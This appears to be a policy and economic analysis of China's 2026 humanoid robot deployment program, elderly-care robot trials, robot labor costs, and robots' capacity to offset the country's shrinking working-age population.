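*From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reports that Shao Hao, who directs the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, considers six months short but says a concentrated effort can help the industry settle on workable designs sooner. That seems a fair defense of the deadline, but it gives more reason to expect useful failures by December than to expect 10,000 working robots.

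### Who measures the results

The user, or an outside body it hires, writes the test and sets the pass mark. The test should cover the robot's success rate at the real job, its effect on efficiency, its safety and reliability, and whether it makes economic sense. A written report follows. If the robot passes, the province or state firm promotes its use at the same site and similar ones. Local governments and firms must also keep the option to withdraw where the technology changes quickly.

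Leaving the test to the user has an advantage, since the user has to keep using the robot afterwards. But the user also belongs to the consortium, and its provincial government or head office has a quota to fill. Two companies could also set very different pass marks for the same job. MIIT and SASAC will assess the program as a whole. Each province may nominate up to ten model projects and each state firm up to five, so the public will probably hear much more about the successes than the failures.

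The planning form counts near-identical jobs at different companies as one and requires applicants to describe the task in measurable terms, which gives some protection against padding. Shanghai's application form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版* (2026), goes further by requiring an estimate of the total investment, the sources of the money and numerical targets for the result.

The sample entry gives the best idea of what officials would regard as good enough. The job is the final check of a battery pack, in which a worker plugs in test connectors that carry several hundred volts and risks an electric arc. The robot has to:

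- recognize the sockets, cables and plugs correctly at least 98% of the time;
- place the plug to within half a millimeter and half a degree;
- take no more than 15 seconds for each plugging operation;
- succeed at least 99% of the time.

These are targets in a made-up example, and the last one would still allow frequent failures. A robot that takes 15 seconds per operation performs 1,920 operations in an eight-hour shift. If 1% fail, that is about 19 failures, or one every 25 minutes. With ten robots on the line, there is a failure every two and a half minutes on average. Unless the robots can detect a failed attempt and retry on their own, the factory still needs a person nearby for much of the day.

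### Who buys humanoids now

Less than 40% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories, warehouses, shops, reception desks and homes. More went to entertainment, research and data collection. Individual makers can depend even more on research and education, which brought in nearly three-quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to its listing prospectus.

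Robots sold as "factory" robots may be used elsewhere. Several of UBTech's largest orders in 2025 were for data-collection centers, including a 159 million yuan order for one in Zigong. At UBTech's average price that year, that sum would buy about 200 full-size robots.

That demand may not last. In *具身智能训练场研究报告* (August 2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and colleagues described a national rush to build such centers. They wrote that many centers duplicate the same tasks and produce limited amounts of usable data, that the data lack variety and don't circulate well, and that nobody has found a sustainable business model. The academy is a state institute that works closely with MIIT, so this criticism comes from within the state system.

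Makers are looking for other customers. UBTech and C&D, a Xiamen logistics and property company, have set up a joint venture that aims to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026). C&D would use robots in its own warehouses, security patrols and public spaces and sell them through its trade contacts. The two companies hope to sell an average of at least 2,500 a year over four years, more than twice the number of full-size robots that UBTech sold in 2025. C&D also has ties to the state, because the city of Xiamen owns its parent company.

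Consumers are a newer market. PrimeBOT, which makes "personal robots" for homes, shops and schools, finished its 10,000th robot on 8 November 2026, two weeks after its 5,000th (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). The company may not have sold them all.

### Robots at work in factories and warehouses

In April 2026 AgiBot livestreamed its G2, a wheeled humanoid, working an eight-hour shift on a production line at contract manufacturer Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang. AgiBot planned to have 100 of the robots deployed in the third quarter and then to move into car, chip and energy plants, according to *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (Economic Information Daily, 2026).

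A full shift in public is harder to fake than a two-minute video, but it is a small sample, and AgiBot chose the factory, the station and the day. Even if the robot never failed during the broadcast, it might not be reliable. If failures come at random, a robot that breaks down once every eight hours on average would still complete an eight-hour shift without failing 37% of the time. If 100 robots each worked one shift each workday for a month, they would log more than 17,000 hours, enough to estimate their reliability.

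By December 2025, CATL, the world's largest battery maker, was using a robot for the job that the planning form describes. The robot, Xiaomo, made by the startup Spirit AI, plugged in connectors for the final test of battery packs. CATL said at the time that it succeeded more than 99% of the time and kept pace with a skilled worker. The company also claimed a threefold gain in daily workload, presumably from running more shifts, since the robot worked at a human pace. The close resemblance to the form's sample entry suggests that officials had CATL's plant in mind when they wrote it.

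The startup Robotera has robots in more than ten logistics centers run by China Post and the courier SF Express. In a summary, Caixin reports that the best of them reach 85% of human efficiency, but it does not identify who measured this.

Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech was aiming for 80% by 2027. The 30 to 50% estimate is the most credible figure, because a company has no reason to understate what its robot can do.

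| Robot and user | Job | Speed against a worker | Failure rate | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 at Longcheer | Tablet production line | – | – | AgiBot broadcast a shift |
| Xiaomo at CATL | Plugging in battery test connectors | About equal | Under 1% | CATL |
| Robotera at China Post and SF Express | Work in logistics centers | Up to 85% | – | Unstated |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, checking quality | 30–50% | – | UBTech |

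None of these figures shows how many hours a robot runs between failures or how many people supervise it. A factory manager would most want these two numbers, and the program's reports could include them if users publish their measurements. Huanqiu (2026), in *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”*, describes a humanoid that puts circuit boards into a tester at a Shenzhen electronics plant, but concedes that most demonstrations still take place in experimental settings and that the robots have a long way to go before they can do real work.

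### What a robot's work costs

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the robot's speed and working hours. UBTech's average price in 2025 was 760,000 yuan, including some services. If a robot lasts five years and repairs, parts and electricity cost 10% of the price each year, it costs 152,000 yuan a year in purchase price and 76,000 in upkeep, or 228,000 in all.

The comparison is with a worker who costs 100,000 yuan a year, including insurance. (China's statistics bureau put average manufacturing pay in 2023 at about 72,000 yuan in private firms and 104,000 yuan in other urban workplaces.) The comparable figure for a robot is its yearly cost divided by the number of workers whose output it matches. For example, a robot working two shifts at 85% of human speed does the work of 1.7 people.

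| Robot's speed | Shifts a day | Cost of one worker's yearly output | Price at which robot and worker cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 456,000 yuan | 167,000 yuan |
| 50% | 2 | 228,000 yuan | 333,000 yuan |
| 85% | 1 | 268,000 yuan | 283,000 yuan |
| 85% | 2 | 134,000 yuan | 567,000 yuan |

The robot costs more than the worker in every row of the table. At the speed UBTech acknowledges, on one shift, it costs more than four times as much. In the most favorable case, its cost is close to the worker's wage, and a third shift would bring it below the wage, to about 89,000 yuan, if the robot could withstand the wear.

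Several assumptions favor the robot. UBTech launched the Walker S2 in 2025, so nobody has run one for five years, and two shifts a day would probably shorten its life. The calculation also leaves out supervision. If one person on the same wage looks after every five robots, each robot's contribution falls by a fifth of a worker per shift, and the figure in the most favorable row rises from 134,000 yuan to about 175,000. But the calculation also omits the value of sparing someone a dangerous job, or of filling a post that nobody wants at 100,000 yuan.

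Lower prices could quickly change the answer. At IDC's average humanoid price of about 205,000 yuan, a robot working a single shift at 85% of human speed would produce a worker's yearly output for about 72,000 yuan. But that average includes many small machines built for laboratories and stage shows, which may not be able to do factory work. Reaching that cost in a factory would require much lower prices for robots that can do the work, or much more capable cheap robots.

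Leasing only shifts the gap from the user to the robot's owner. A user who pays by results would pay at most 170,000 yuan a year for the output in the last row, and the owner would lose 58,000 yuan. A maker with plenty of investors' money might accept that loss for a while to gain customers and data, so a rise in the number of leased robots during 2026 would be weak evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

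### Specialized machines and general ones

A month before the program began, the International Federation of Robotics, whose members include the big makers of industrial robots, published *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). It predicts no mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term, and describes their use in real production as limited to demonstrators and pilot projects.

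The argument is that an industrial robot, usually an arm, has only the joints its task requires. Having fewer joints makes the arm easier to control, and therefore faster and more reliable. Factory work often repeats the same movement at high speed with millimeter precision. For that work, the extra joints of a human-shaped body add cost and sources of error without any benefit. The human body is also not the best shape for every job. The federation sees a better opportunity for humanoids in services, where moving around and dealing with people matter more.

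The federation also says the five-year plan places the commercialization of humanoids towards the end of the period, but the plan gives no such date. The federation forecasts that ordinary industrial robots will widely adopt AI within five to ten years, which would threaten humanoid makers more than late commercialization would. If a fixed arm with a camera and a good model can learn to handle unfamiliar parts, it takes over some of the work meant for humanoids.

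Makers argue that humanoid robots could do jobs that fixed arms have left to people, such as the battery test on the planning form. The plant makes many types of pack in small batches, so an engineer would have to keep redesigning a conventional automated station, while a person just picks up a different plug. A general-purpose robot would need new training for each type but no new machinery. It could stand where the worker stood, use the same tools, and move to another station when orders changed. Once one robot had learned a skill, the maker could copy that skill to every other robot of that model. Because the same machine would serve many industries, makers could produce it in far larger numbers, which should lower the price.

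Yao Maoqing, a senior vice president at AgiBot, calls 2026 the first year of real deployment and expects the industry to move from customer trials to self-sustaining businesses, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). In line with that forecast, AgiBot plans to expand use of its G2 robot from tablet manufacturing to the car, chip and energy industries.

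The federation has the stronger argument for work that seldom changes, while the makers' case is strongest when tasks change often. But the program favors work that seldom changes. Its organizers want workplaces with clear conditions and a high degree of standardization, which makes sense if the robots have to succeed within six months, but a conventional machine is also most likely to be cheaper there. The G2's wheels are a similar compromise, suited to flat factory floors.

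A humanoid that does a single job all day competes with industrial robots at the kind of work they are built for. The makers will be proved right only if one robot can learn a second and a third job at much less cost than buying another machine. The planning form has a box for applicants who intend to take their robots into a different industry, but it is empty in the sample entry.

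## The trial of care robots in homes and nursing institutions

The 2026 program favors workplaces where conditions seldom change, but in elderly care they vary with each resident's body, illness and bathroom. MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees elderly care, began a separate trial of robots for this work in 2025, and it runs through 2027.

The ministries will assess the two-year projects when they end, in about September 2027. Until then, the best evidence comes from care homes in China and Japan, where machines are fairly good at detecting that something is wrong but much less useful for the lifting, washing and toileting that wear caregivers out.

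### The terms of the trial

A notice from MIIT and the Ministry of Civil Affairs (2025), *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, sets minimum requirements for each product in the trial. The notice is dated 26 May 2025, and China Daily reported its release on 9 June. A home robot must be used in at least 200 households, with at least 200 units in all. A robot for communities or institutions must be used in at least 20 sites, with at least 20 units in all. Both kinds must stay in use for at least six months. Some accounts give 200 households and 20 care institutions as the minimum size of the whole trial, but these figures apply to each product.

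Applicants had to be registered in China, have a clean record for three years and be able to produce in volume. The ministries encouraged robot makers, universities and care providers to apply together. Each organization could lead one project and join up to three more. Provinces sent in nominations by 10 July 2025, and the ministries announced the chosen projects that September, according to China Daily's *Strong policy support* (2026).

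The notice has no budget. It offers publicity, unspecified support for the best projects, and encouragement to provinces to add money of their own.

On the application form, applicants set a target failure rate, defined as the share of robots that break down during the trial, so a robot that fails once counts the same as one that fails every week. They also set a target for user satisfaction and explain how they will compare care before and after the robot arrives. This comparison can easily mislead, because frail people's health changes a good deal in six months with or without a robot. The form has no specific question about how many hours of a caregiver's time the robot saves, which is probably what a care home manager would most like to know.

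### Care work, task by task

The notice lists 15 kinds of use in homes, seven in communities and six in institutions, plus a catch-all. The 28 listed uses range from turning a bedridden person to booking a hospital appointment.

Physical care is harder than it looks. Someone who can't move needs turning every few hours to prevent pressure sores, which form where bone presses on skin. To move that person into a chair, a caregiver rolls them onto one side, brings their legs over the edge of the bed, raises their trunk, takes their weight, turns them and lowers them into the seat. The person's knees can give way at any point. Caregivers also wash, dress and feed people and help them use the toilet, often when the person is confused or in pain.

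| Task | Machines | What they can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for falls and emergencies | Radar and door sensors, smart mattresses, patrol robots | Raise an alarm, after which a person has to come |
| Company and reminders | Companion robots | Chat, give medicine reminders, make video calls |
| Walking and exercise | Exoskeletons, standing and walking aids | Support or move weak legs |
| Toileting | Mobile toilet robots, smart beds | Help some people who can sit up and call |
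| Turning and lifting | Smart beds, transfer machines | Take some of the weight; few mature products |
| Bathing | Bathing machines | Few mature products |
| Feeding | Robot arms with a spoon | Feed people who can sit up and swallow safely |

According to the market analysis *550万护理缺口，养老机器人能填补吗？* (Wang, 2026), the robot functions that are easiest to build are mostly not the ones care homes lack staff for. Unlike a factory arm, a machine that lifts a person has to continuously monitor posture and force, and react at once if the person slips.

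An exoskeleton is a motorized frame that a person wears. The newest are light. *“赛博护工”走入养老场景* (Wu, 2026) describes one from a Hunan company that is two centimeters thick and fits under ordinary clothes. Another maker, Anhui Sanlian, first sold its exoskeletons mainly for recovery after surgery and for mountain climbing, but most of its users are now in care facilities, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). The notice also proposes exoskeletons for caregivers, which could protect their backs but would not remove the need for a caregiver to be present.

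The toilet robot Wu describes, from the Shenzhen company Yueshang, comes closer to replacing a caregiver's visit. It drives to the bed when someone presses a button, serves as a toilet, and empties and cleans itself. The company designed it for people who have trouble moving but know when they need the toilet. That presumably excludes many people who need the most help, such as those with advanced dementia.

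Companion robots get much of the attention but have only about 6% of the world market for care robots. Rehabilitation machines have 60%, and nursing equipment such as smart beds and transfer machines has 34%. Huanqiu's *国家部署攻关与应用 养老机器人迭代升级* (2025) credits these shares to the International Federation of Robotics.

### Where humanoids fit in

Humanoids play hardly any part in this work so far. AIREC, a humanoid at Waseda University in Japan, can help a person roll over, sit up and put on socks. Wang reports that its project leader expects it to reach hospitals and care homes only around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen.

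Separately, the Wuhan company Hubei Giga World Robot announced a free trial of 100 humanoids that will do housework in ordinary households, starting in the third quarter of 2026. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot makes the bed, cooks tomatoes and eggs, and cleans the toilet. A robot that could really do all this would help a frail person living alone, even if it never lifted anyone.

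Chinese policy on humanoid robots in care has shifted a little. In December 2024 the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that promote them for elderly care, along with brain-computer interfaces and AI (gov.cn, 2025). The trial notice, issued five months later, does not mention humanoids. Neither does the government's latest care plan, of November 2026, as Cheng Zijiao (2026) points out in *不追人形网红，养老机器人要走务实路线*. Like the International Federation of Robotics on factory work, Cheng prefers simpler, single-purpose machines, adding that staff learn to use them faster and that a humanoid failure that would only spoil a demonstration on stage is an accident when it happens beside an old person.

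### What care homes in China have found

A 1,100-square-meter care station in Yizhuang, a Beijing suburb, has tried more than 40 kinds of robot. Within five months it had dropped over ten of them. One of these, a lifelike robot that cost 700,000 to 800,000 yuan and could trade lines of poetry with residents, lasted a week.

A simpler robot, Datou Aliang, has done better. Its Nanjing maker cut the price from about 300,000 yuan to under 20,000 by limiting it to a few jobs, such as night rounds and medicine reminders. Nearly 300 institutions now have it, according to Wang. In *养老我来验* (Yangtse Evening Post, 2026), a reporter lay down on the floor at the company, and four seconds later the robot announced that it had alerted the family. That test was much easier than detecting a person slumped behind a bathroom door would be.

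Door sensors and smoke detectors are simpler still. More than 600 people in Hefei, mostly aged 80 or over and living alone, have them at home. The devices produce around a dozen alerts a day, or one per home about every 50 days, and relatives or community workers follow up each one. Xinhua does not say how many were real emergencies. The door sensor sends an alert when a door has not moved for 24 hours, so a person who fell just after coming home could lie there for a day before this sensor raised the alarm.

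These numbers are small for a country the size of China. Adoption is about 1.2% for specialized nursing robots and under 10% for home-care robots, according to a 2026 report by MIIT's software and integrated-circuit center, which Wang summarizes. Only 37% of the relevant products in the government's 2024 catalogue of smart elderly-care technology had reached commercial scale.

### Safety, privacy and loneliness

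The trial addresses safety mostly through procedural rules. Makers must have the required certificates before they start, provide trained safety staff, and write a report every two months. The ministries can expel a project after an accident or for failing to correct a serious hazard. Some makers also design for stability. The Yueshang toilet robot, for example, has a wide, low base and wheels that lock when someone leans on it.

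It is still unclear who pays if a robot drops someone. Cost and unclear liability were among care homes' main complaints at a meeting held by Shanghai's civil affairs bureau in March 2026, according to Caixun's *科技向善，康养有度！AI 养老机器人加速落地* (2026), a promotional article that is nevertheless frank about the problems. A small care home with little money may reasonably wait until a court or an insurer has settled who is liable.

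Engineers respond to privacy concerns by saying that a machine doesn't need a camera. Radar can detect a fall, and the toilet robot navigates with 15 non-visual sensors. But going without a camera works only for some tasks. Relatives who get an alarm usually want to see what has happened, and Datou Aliang offers them video. A robot at a Hefei community center analyzes people's faces, eyes and small movements to assess their mental health. The trial notice requires makers to guard against leaks of personal data, but it has no rule on how someone with dementia could agree to such monitoring or refuse it.

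Some object that robots could make older people lonelier by giving families and care homes an excuse to visit less. Older people themselves seem to want the machines for safety more than company. Han Gang, a 70-year-old in Nanjing who tried a companion robot, cared most about its emergency button, because an acquaintance had died at home alone. People interviewed in the street for *一键呼叫、助餐助浴、康复机器人* (CCTV News, 2026) mentioned needing fall alarms and simpler devices, but also day centers, canteens, elevators and old neighbors.

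Hao Longlong, deputy head of a care company, gave the usual reply at the Shanghai meeting that the robot should help caregivers and leave the human side of care to people. Whether this happens depends on what managers do with the hours saved. They could let caregivers sit with residents for longer or employ fewer caregivers.

### Evidence from Japanese nursing homes

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a 2024 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston used repeated surveys of Japanese nursing homes to study the effects of robots. Homes that adopted robots had more staff afterwards and kept them longer. Productivity rose, and caregivers spent more of their time on care that needs a human touch. The homes also used physical restraints less, and residents had fewer pressure sores. Restraint use may have fallen because staff sometimes restrain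 people for fear that they will get up and fall unseen, and bed sensors make unseen falls less likely.

The study is much better evidence than a maker's demonstration, but the robots may not have caused all of the benefit it found. Well-run homes with money to spare are more likely both to buy robots and to hire and keep staff. A 2026 survey of 4,688 long-term care facilities by Keio University researchers is consistent with this. It found that 1,250 had at least one care robot, and that larger facilities with better computer systems were more likely to have them. A poor home that bought the same sensors might benefit less.

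Only about 27% of facilities had one, although Japan has promoted care robots for over a decade. Its government raised subsidies for care technology from 5.39 billion yen in fiscal 2021 to 12.24 billion yen in fiscal 2023. According to Wang, staffing accounts for 60 to 70% of a Japanese nursing home's costs and the average surplus is about 2.4%, so the homes that most need to save labor can't easily afford the machines.

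### The 5.5 million missing caregivers

The usual figure for China's caregiver shortage is 5.5 million. It comes from the same MIIT center's report, which says that China needs about 6 million caregivers and has about 500,000. The center also helps the ministries organize the robot trial, so it has some interest in reporting a large shortage.

The shortfall of 5.5 million caregivers is better read as a measure of how much care relatives would hand over if someone else could provide it and pay for it, since employers aren't trying to fill that many vacancies. Nearly 35 million older people in China can't look after themselves, and officials expect the number to reach 46 million by 2035, according to China Daily (2025). Six million caregivers would mean one for about every six of today's 35 million. The present 500,000 mean one for every 70, which is possible only because families provide most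 of the care.

Robots are far from making up for a caregiver shortage of that size. The center expects the Chinese market for elderly-care robots to exceed 10 billion yuan in 2026, or about 1,800 yuan for each caregiver the country lacks.

### Who would pay

Wang gives typical prices of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan for a companion robot and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for an advanced nursing robot. Some patrol robots rent for nearly 80,000 yuan a year, close to the 100,000 yuan used earlier as the yearly cost of a factory worker, but they can't change bed sheets. Datou Aliang sells for under 20,000 yuan, which makes it far easier for a care home to buy.

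Families can also rent some exoskeletons in Guangzhou and Shanghai for about 800 yuan a month. Public help for families at home mostly pays for human carers. Shenyang, for example, gives households with a disabled older person a 60% discount on care services, worth up to 500 yuan a month.

Long-term care insurance, a public scheme that pays toward the care of disabled people, could change the market most. Its pilots have grown from 49 cities to 70. The national catalogue of covered items, issued in September 2025, lists 36, all of them services, including help with eating, toileting and hygiene (gmt8press, *The first national directory of long-term care services projects has been released*, 2025). A few places, such as Binzhou in Shandong, are starting to let the insurance pay for renting assistive devices, which can cut a user's share to about 17 yuan a month. If other cities followed, makers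 would have a customer for lifting and toileting machines that few families or care homes could buy outright.

### The plan's targets for care

Under the five-year plan, nursing beds, which are equipped for people who need hands-on care, should rise from 68% to 73% of beds in elderly care institutions. This is one of the plan's anticipatory indicators. The government also intends to bring 2,000 older public institutions up to at least the second grade of the national standard and to raise the coverage of community care facilities to 70%.

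In November 2026 four government bodies, led by the NDRC, published an implementation plan that repeats these figures. It also encourages service robots, exoskeletons and other devices suited to elderly care, as well as areas where people can try them. This lower-level plan makes the link between robots and aging that is missing from the five-year plan, but sets no numerical target or deadline for these devices.

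The bed target looks easy to reach. China had 7.68 million care beds at the end of 2025, according to Zhou's *国家发展改革委等部门：到2030年养老机构护理型床位占比达到73%* (2026). The indicator excludes those in community facilities, so if the total stays the same, a rise of five percentage points requires at most about 380,000 more nursing beds. Central investment of 14 billion yuan, which also covered nurseries, helped build more than 100,000 nursing beds in 2026 alone, according to iFeng's *事关“一老一小”，国务院同意，养老托育新政发布* (2026). Special government bonds paid for about 110,000 pieces of new equipment in public homes.

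Staffing those beds will be harder, and none of the plan's three figures covers caregivers. Yu and Xiong (2026) report in *扩大“一老一小”服务有效供给* that some regions already have underused care facilities, partly because the buildings are old and the services don't match what people need. They also report that a shortage of trained staff is holding the industry back. At one caregiver for every four residents, 380,000 occupied nursing beds would need about 95,000 caregivers, almost a fifth of the present workforce.

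## Whether robots can make up for a shrinking workforce

China may have too few people for many kinds of work, including caregiving. Its working-age population, usually defined there as people aged 16 to 59, fell by 6.6 million in 2025 and will keep falling for decades. According to ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China’s Push for Automation* (2020), government planners saw easing this problem as one of the most important roles for AI and automation. Analysts in The Star's *As China’s population falls, 300,000-strong robot army keeps factories humming* (2025) think robots are now offsetting some of the decline.

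The argument for robots depends on four claims: the workforce is shrinking, some employers can't fill their jobs, robots can do those jobs, and robots cost less than the alternatives. The first is certain. The other three hold fairly well for factories and poorly for most other work. Industrial robots may be replacing about as many workers as Chinese factories lose to aging, while humanoids replace hardly any. But China doesn't need a robot for every worker who retires, because output per worker is growing much faster than the workforce is shrinking.

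### How fast the workforce is falling

China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, to 1,404.9 million at year-end, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports smaller declines of 2.08 million in 2023 and 1.39 million in 2024. Births recovered to 9.54 million in 2024, then dropped to 7.92 million in 2025. There were 14.7 million births in 2019, according to *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

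The workforce is shrinking faster than the population because the generation leaving it is much larger than the one entering it. Chinese women had around 25 million babies a year in the late 1960s, and those children are now turning 60. The number of people aged 60 and over grew by 13 million in 2025 even though about 10 million people in that age group died, so about 23 million people must have turned 60 that year, while only about 17 million turned 16.

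| Millions of people | End of 2025 | 2030, at the 2025 pace | 2035, at the 2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 1,405 | 1,388 | 1,371 |
| Aged 16–59 | 851 | 818 | 785 |
| Aged 60 and over | 323 | 389 | 454 |

The last two columns repeat the changes of 2025 every year, which is crude but probably not far wrong. The 2020 census counted about 121 million people aged 50 to 54, who will nearly all pass 60 by 2030, and 90 million children aged 5 to 9, who will replace them. That is a loss of about 31 million before any deaths, compared with 33 million in the table. In the United Nations' 2024 medium projection, the total population is about 1.40 billion in 2030 and 1.37 billion in 2035, also close to the table.

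The figure for older people in 2035 is probably somewhat too high, because deaths will rise and fewer people will turn 60 in the early 2030s. But The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports a figure of 400 million by 2035, which looks too low. At the present pace, China would reach 400 million in late 2031.

A baby boom that began in 2026 would add no workers during the five-year plan, because children born that year will not turn 16 until 2042.

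The age limits matter more, because international statistics usually count people up to 64 as working-age, and China has nearly 100 million people aged 60 to 64. Many of them already work, especially on farms. Yuan Xin, a demographer at Nankai University, argues in Beijing Review (2026) that the shrinking population is still massive and has great potential to produce and consume. With 851 million people aged 16 to 59, China isn't short of workers in general, though employers can still be short of particular kinds of workers.

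### Which jobs are hard to fill

In the early 2020s the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published a quarterly list of the 100 occupations in which openings most exceeded applicants, using data from public employment agencies in about 100 cities. Salespeople, waiters, security guards, cleaners, domestic workers and couriers regularly ranked near the top, along with lathe operators and welders.

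Most of these are service jobs with modest pay, long hours or high turnover. An opening for a waiter can mean that the restaurant pays too little or that its waiters keep leaving. The list therefore measures how hard it is to hire at the wage on offer, and can't show that the country lacks people able to do the work.

Robots suit only some of this work. Factories have used welding robots for decades, and a computer-controlled machine tool can do much of a lathe operator's work. Cleaners and domestic workers, however, move between cluttered rooms and deal with whatever they find. Industry executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say that humanoids still struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from a programmed routine, as most of a cleaner's work does.

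Companies buy robots mainly where the work is regular. The electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in China in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Together they accounted for 72% of installations. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports that installations fell by 37% in food and beverages and by 92% in textiles. Food installations had risen by 86% the year before, so a single year's fall is weak evidence of a trend. But cloth is hard for machines to grip because it is soft, and garment factories still need many workers.

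### Where the missing 30 million came from

Articles on Chinese robots often say that manufacturing would be short of nearly 30 million workers by 2025. The figure comes from *制造业人才发展规划指南*, a guide to developing skilled people for manufacturing that the education ministry, the human resources ministry and MIIT issued in December 2016. The figure covers ten favored industries, and the table gives the four with the largest gaps.

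| Millions of skilled people | In 2015 | Forecast need in 2025 | "Gap" in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 10.5 | 20.0 | 9.5 |
| Power equipment | 8.2 | 17.3 | 9.1 |
| Machine tools and robots | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| New materials | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| All ten industries | 32.1 | 61.9 | 29.9 |

The gap in every row is just the forecast for 2025 minus the number of people in 2015. The three ministries subtracted nothing for the students who would graduate or the workers who would change industries in those ten years. What they published is a forecast of how much ten industries would need to grow their skilled staff, and later writers turned it into a count of empty posts. (Some add that manufacturing would lack 48% of the people it needs, which is 29.9 divided by 61.9.)

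The forecast was for 2025, when manufacturing output grew by 6.4%. That growth would be very unlikely if the sector lacked half its workers. The ministries were also counting *rencai*, people with professional or technical skills, so many of the posts would be for engineers and technicians. Assembly-line robots don't fill those posts, and they need people to install, program and repair them.

### How many workers the robots replace

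MIIT expects China to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If all of them were put to work and each did half as much as a person, the top of the range UBTech gives for its own robot, they would replace 50,000 workers. That is less than 1% of one year's fall in the working-age population. At that level of output per robot, China would have to put 13 million humanoids to work every year to cover the whole fall.

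Counting each humanoid as half a worker may underestimate future robots, but it greatly overestimates the many humanoids that now dance on stages or collect training data. The table applies more generous assumptions, first to humanoids and then to industrial robots.

| Robots added in a year | Workers replaced by each | Workers replaced in all | Share of the 6.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 humanoids | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.8% |
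| 100,000 humanoids, two shifts at 85% of human speed | 1.7 | 170,000 | 2.6% |
| 750,000 humanoids, IDC's world forecast for 2030 | 1 | 750,000 | 11% |
| 354,000 industrial robots | 1 | 354,000 | 5% |
| 354,000 industrial robots | 3.3 | 1,170,000 | 18% |

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 20% in a year and 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that each robot added in the United States between 1990 and 2007 reduced national employment by about 3.3 workers, after allowing for some of the jobs that robots create. Their estimate gives a sense of scale, but it shouldn't be expected to fit China exactly because it comes from another country and period.

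Even on the most favorable of these assumptions, a record year of installations offsets less than a fifth of the fall. But manufacturing employs only about a sixth of Chinese workers. If factories lose workers to aging in proportion to their size, they lose about 1.1 million a year, almost exactly the number replaced by robots in the last row. The match is partly luck, and the true loss is probably larger because young people dislike factory work. Still, it suggests that robots could keep China's factories going with fewer people, though not that they could make up for the shrinking workforce as a whole.

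The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year on average until 2029, partly because of labor shortages. That would bring installations to between 430,000 and 520,000 in 2029. At 3.3 workers each, the robots installed that year would offset 21 to 26% of the yearly fall.

### Counting the industrial robots

China had 2,027,000 industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Adding the 354,000 installed in 2025 and subtracting some 40,000 retired ones (the federation assumes that a robot lasts 12 years) gives about 2.3 million at the end of 2025. Even if each one replaces 3.3 workers, together they do the work of about 7.7 million people, a little more than the country loses from its working-age population in 14 months.

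China's statistics bureau reports a much higher figure, 773,000 industrial robots produced in 2025. Exports can't explain the difference, because by the federation's definition the whole world installed only 603,000 robots that year, about 249,000 of them outside China. The bureau must be counting simpler machines that the federation leaves out, so comparing its figure with the number of missing workers would greatly overstate how far robots can replace them. The bureau also reports 18.6 million service robots, most of them presumably vacuum cleaners.

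Claims that China is already one of the most automated countries rest on another unreliable figure. The International Federation of Robotics used to rank China third for robot density, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023. After the bureau issued new labor data, the federation put the 2024 figure at 166, which ranks 22nd. The density fell because the estimated number of manufacturing workers rose, not because China had fewer robots. The old figure implied about 37 million manufacturing workers and the new one about 122 million, which is more believable for a country that manufactures so much.

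The revision leaves robot makers a lot of room to grow. Germany has 449 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and South Korea has 1,220. To match Germany with today's factory workforce, China would need about 5.5 million robots, which would take about ten years at the present rate. At 3.3 workers per robot, the extra 3.2 million robots would replace about 10 million workers. The working-age population will fall by about 66 million over the same period.

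### Aging and automation in other countries

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) gives the argument its best support. Middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories. In the paper's theory, as a population ages, there are fewer of them for each older worker, so their wages rise and it pays companies to automate.

They tested this by comparing countries between the early 1990s and 2014. They measured aging as the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to workers aged 21 to 55. In countries where that ratio rose by ten percentage points more than elsewhere, companies added about 0.9 more robots per thousand workers. The average country added about three per thousand over the period. Aging alone accounted for roughly a third of the differences between countries in how fast they adopted robots. As the theory predicts, the effect was strongest in industries that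 rely on middle-aged workers and have tasks that are easy to automate. Companies in aging countries also patented more automation technology.

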